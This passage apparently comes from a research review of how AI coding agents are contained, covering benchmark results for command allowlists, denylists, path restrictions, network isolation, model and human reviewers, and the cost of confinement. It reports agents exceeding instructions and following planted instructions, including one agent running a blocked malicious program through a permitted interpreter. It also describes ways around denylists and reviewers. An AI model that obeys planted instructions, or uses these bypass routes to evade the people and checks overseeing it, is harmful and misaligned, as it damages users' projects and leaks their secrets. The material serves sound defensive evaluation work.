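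Network limits have a similar weakness, because every permitted domain is a possible route for a leak. Anthropic's documentation warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs after failures along permitted network paths. The strictest policy in *Permission Denied* permits 205 domains for software development. It also lets the agent read files anywhere, because its file limits are meant to prevent tampering, not leaks.

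### Protections switched on and off

Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of individual protections using the 23 coding tasks in HarnessSecurity-Bench. They tested six harnesses, all running the same model, GLM-5.2: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2,500 trials, each in a fresh container, with ten trials for each combination of task, harness and setting.

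Every task combines a legitimate request with planted instructions that look like ordinary project material. In one task, the user asks the agent to change how a job scheduler retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying the job queue as a necessary step, and the release notes include a request for a secret build token.

Zhu and colleagues checked the requested work and the attack's effects separately. The scheduler task has nine checks for the work and five for the attack. The checks are based on files, databases and what the attacker's server received, not on the agent's account of what it did. "Attack success" is the share of attack checks that found the intended effect, not the share of trials in which an attack succeeded. "Utility" is the share of work checks that the agent passed.

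The table compares each protection switched off and on. A path restriction limits which files the agent may read or write.

| Protection | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on | Change in utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% | −1.5 |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% | +5.2 |
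| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% | +0.3 |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% | −34.0 |

The rows can't be used to rank the protections, because each protection was tested on its own tasks and attacks. With no protection, the attacks used to test the denylist succeeded less than half as often as those used to test the allowlist. The figures for read-only mode are based on very few successes, since 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it and one succeeded with it.

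The losses in utility also depend on the tasks. With network isolation, agents passed 162 fewer work checks, 161 of which required network access. In one task, Claude Code had to install packages from an online registry, and the installation triggered the data leak, so blocking the registry prevented both the installation and the leak. Most of the 34-point loss in read-only mode came from tasks that involve writing, as 347 of the 367 lost checks required a lasting change.

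The denylist raised utility because some attacks had damaged the agents' work. With the denylist, agents passed 29 more checks, 15 of them on reports by Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot that no longer contained secret key material.

The effect of path restriction varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. It reduced the number of attack effects from 40 of 40 to none in Codex and from 36 to none in gptme. In Claude Code, the number was 39 with or without it, and in Qwen Code it fell only from 37 to 36. Codex's restriction is its operating-system sandbox. Claude Code and Qwen Code may have restricted only the built-in file tools and left the shell unrestricted, a gap that Zhong and colleagues found in several agents.

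With the allowlist in place, 18.3% of attack effects remained in Qwen Code and 95% in gptme. In one Qwen Code trial, the filter rejected the malicious program that the planted instructions described as a required check, and the agent then ran it through a permitted language interpreter. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

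The denylist's 1.3% says little about how complete the lists were. Let *H* be the set of commands that can cause a certain harm, *B* the set that the denylist blocks, and *T* the commands in the test, all of them in *H*. The test measures

|*T* \ *B*| / |*T*|,

the share of the tested commands that get past the list. An attacker who can read the rules needs only one command in *H* \ *B*. If 20 commands can delete a file and the test uses only the two on the denylist, the measured attack success is 0%, although 18 other commands still work.

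The result for gptme shows how much depends on this overlap. gptme isn't among the four harnesses in the table because its built-in denylist was always on. With that list, 24 of 60 attack effects (40%) remained, the same rate as in Claude Code, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot with their denylists off. The list presumably didn't cover the commands these attacks used.

Jing warns that rules tuned to a fixed set of cases can easily pass that set. The gate classified all 61 of Jing's own cases correctly, but on 216 cases adapted from an earlier Windows benchmark, it allowed 30 it should have stopped. Jing attributes 20 of these to faulty adaptation. The other ten could be real blind spots, because the Windows rules protected certain folders by name, while the Linux gate protects areas of the file system.

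A partial remedy is to keep some attacks secret from the people who repair the defense. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this when it tested Claude Code's auto mode. It showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. The improved reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the withheld set suggest that the repair wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had seen. But that set is also fixed, and an attacker who could experiment with the improved reviewer might do better.

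Fixed tests are more informative about a sandbox than about a denylist. A sandbox that blocks every write outside a folder also blocks writes by programs that nobody thought to test. An attacker must either exploit a flaw in the sandbox itself, such as the one in Claude Code's domain name check, or do harm within the sandbox's limits.

### Review by people and by models

Even with a sandbox, someone has to judge requests to work outside it and permitted actions that the user might not want. Users rarely refuse when asked. Giri and Raina (2026) report a week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*. The agent requested permission for 15.8% of its tool calls, and users granted 97.1% of these requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned off approvals from the start. On November 10, 2026, Kiro introduced a second model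 that approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user.

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Its block rate stayed the same in long sessions.

These commands were plainly dangerous, and auto mode does worse when the answer depends on what the user wanted. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change,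 for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases found a miss rate of 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Part of the miss rate comes from a decision to avoid false alarms. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews only those, so it cannot catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

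The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly.

Auto mode also limits retries by handing the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts aren't independent, because the reviewer will probably give similar actions the same verdict, but unlimited attempts would still help an attacker.

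Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Prompt injection tests show less about how much a reviewer helps Claude. None of the attacks in the Trajectory Labs evaluation succeeded against the three Claude models that ran in auto mode, but they rarely succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer either, so auto mode had little to prevent. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Codex's reviewer lowered that rate to 5.83%.

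### What happens without a reviewer

HarnessSecurity-Bench also tested removing approval checks, which raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and utility from 77.1% to 95.4%. The approver was another model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the difference doesn't measure the value of human approval.

The same reviewer worked much better in some harnesses than in others. In Gemini CLI, it reduced the attack effects from 60 of 60 to two and lowered utility by only 2.3 points. In Codex, 49 of 60 effects remained. Since the reviewer used the same criteria everywhere, the most likely explanation is that the harnesses differed in which actions they submitted for review.

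In Li's tests with ten models, attacks succeeded far less often with a model judge than with Roo Code's rule-based filter. They succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without protection, 56 with the filter and 6 with the judge. Agents completed 93 of 100 harmless tasks without protection, 84 with the filter and 87 with the judge, so the judge interfered slightly less with their work. However, the judge was much slower, taking a median of about six seconds per task compared with two milliseconds for the filter.

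### Reviewing only what the sandbox can't settle

A harness can save most of that time by asking the reviewer only about actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases, the agent found a safer way to continue. In the other three it stopped to ask the user, compared with 720 interruptions under manual approval.

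The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than it should. It refused 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run code remotely, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, partly because the reviewer classified some of those actions as not serious enough to block.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no firm guarantee. Human and AI testers had misled it into approving commands. Actions inside the sandbox also never reach it, so it can't stop an agent from damaging the project the agent is allowed to edit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment.

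When the reviewer receives too many harmless requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to adjust the sandbox, for instance by making one more folder writable, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This is sound advice because it is easier to work out the most an agent could do with one extra folder than to predict how a model will apply a more lenient instruction.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

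Like a filter, a reviewer that reads only the command can miss its effects, because the text may not reveal them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents CAPER, which uses a sandbox to record a command's effects and gives the reviewer a short report before it decides. In one example, the user asked for a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a database update deleted three tables. The user had requested exactly these commands, and Claude Code's auto mode allowed them. CAPER blocked both because its reports showed the changed file and the smaller database, and the agent then completed the tasks safely.

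The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for a full record of what the command did. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report. The two examples show how the method can help but don't measure how often it does. A trial run can also differ from the real one, for example when the command depends on a server that the sandbox can't reach.

### The cost of a hardened environment

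Confinement can also make an agent's legitimate work harder. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three levels of confinement. At the most permissive level, agents had administrator rights, an open network and writable files. The middle level removed only the administrator rights, and the strictest also limited the network and the file system.

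Under the strictest policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The largest drop in success rate was 18.3 percentage points and the largest increase in cost was 167.3%, though these were for different models.

| Model | Change in task success (points) | Change in average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

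The strictest policy made seven of the tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. Excluding those tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the benchmark's checks also caused false failures. One check passed only if a tool was in a particular system folder. When Davidovich and colleagues let agents install the tool elsewhere, success on that task rose from zero to 80.6%.

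On the 82 possible tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full set of limits. Losing administrator rights therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the drop. A team whose agents already run without those rights might lose much less by adding file and network limits, although its work may need the network more than these tasks did.

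Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. To find the source of the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy. When the task was to build a compiler, the success rate stayed at about 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled. Almost all of the extra cost across the two tasks came from workarounds, such as building tools from source when the agent couldn't download them.

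A team can predict much of this effect before running any agent. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's official solution under the strictest policy. The solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the agents' success rate on those fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For another 32 tasks, the official solution failed but a different one worked. The agents' success rate on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost rose about 2.6-fold.

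The agents in this study got no explanation of the limits and saw only ordinary error messages. Those that hit a network block hit one 10.5 times per run on average, so some of the expense may come from repeating attempts that could never succeed. LeanGuard's agents repeated blocked calls less often when it reported which rule they had broken. A harness could likewise list the available folders and servers for its agent at the start.
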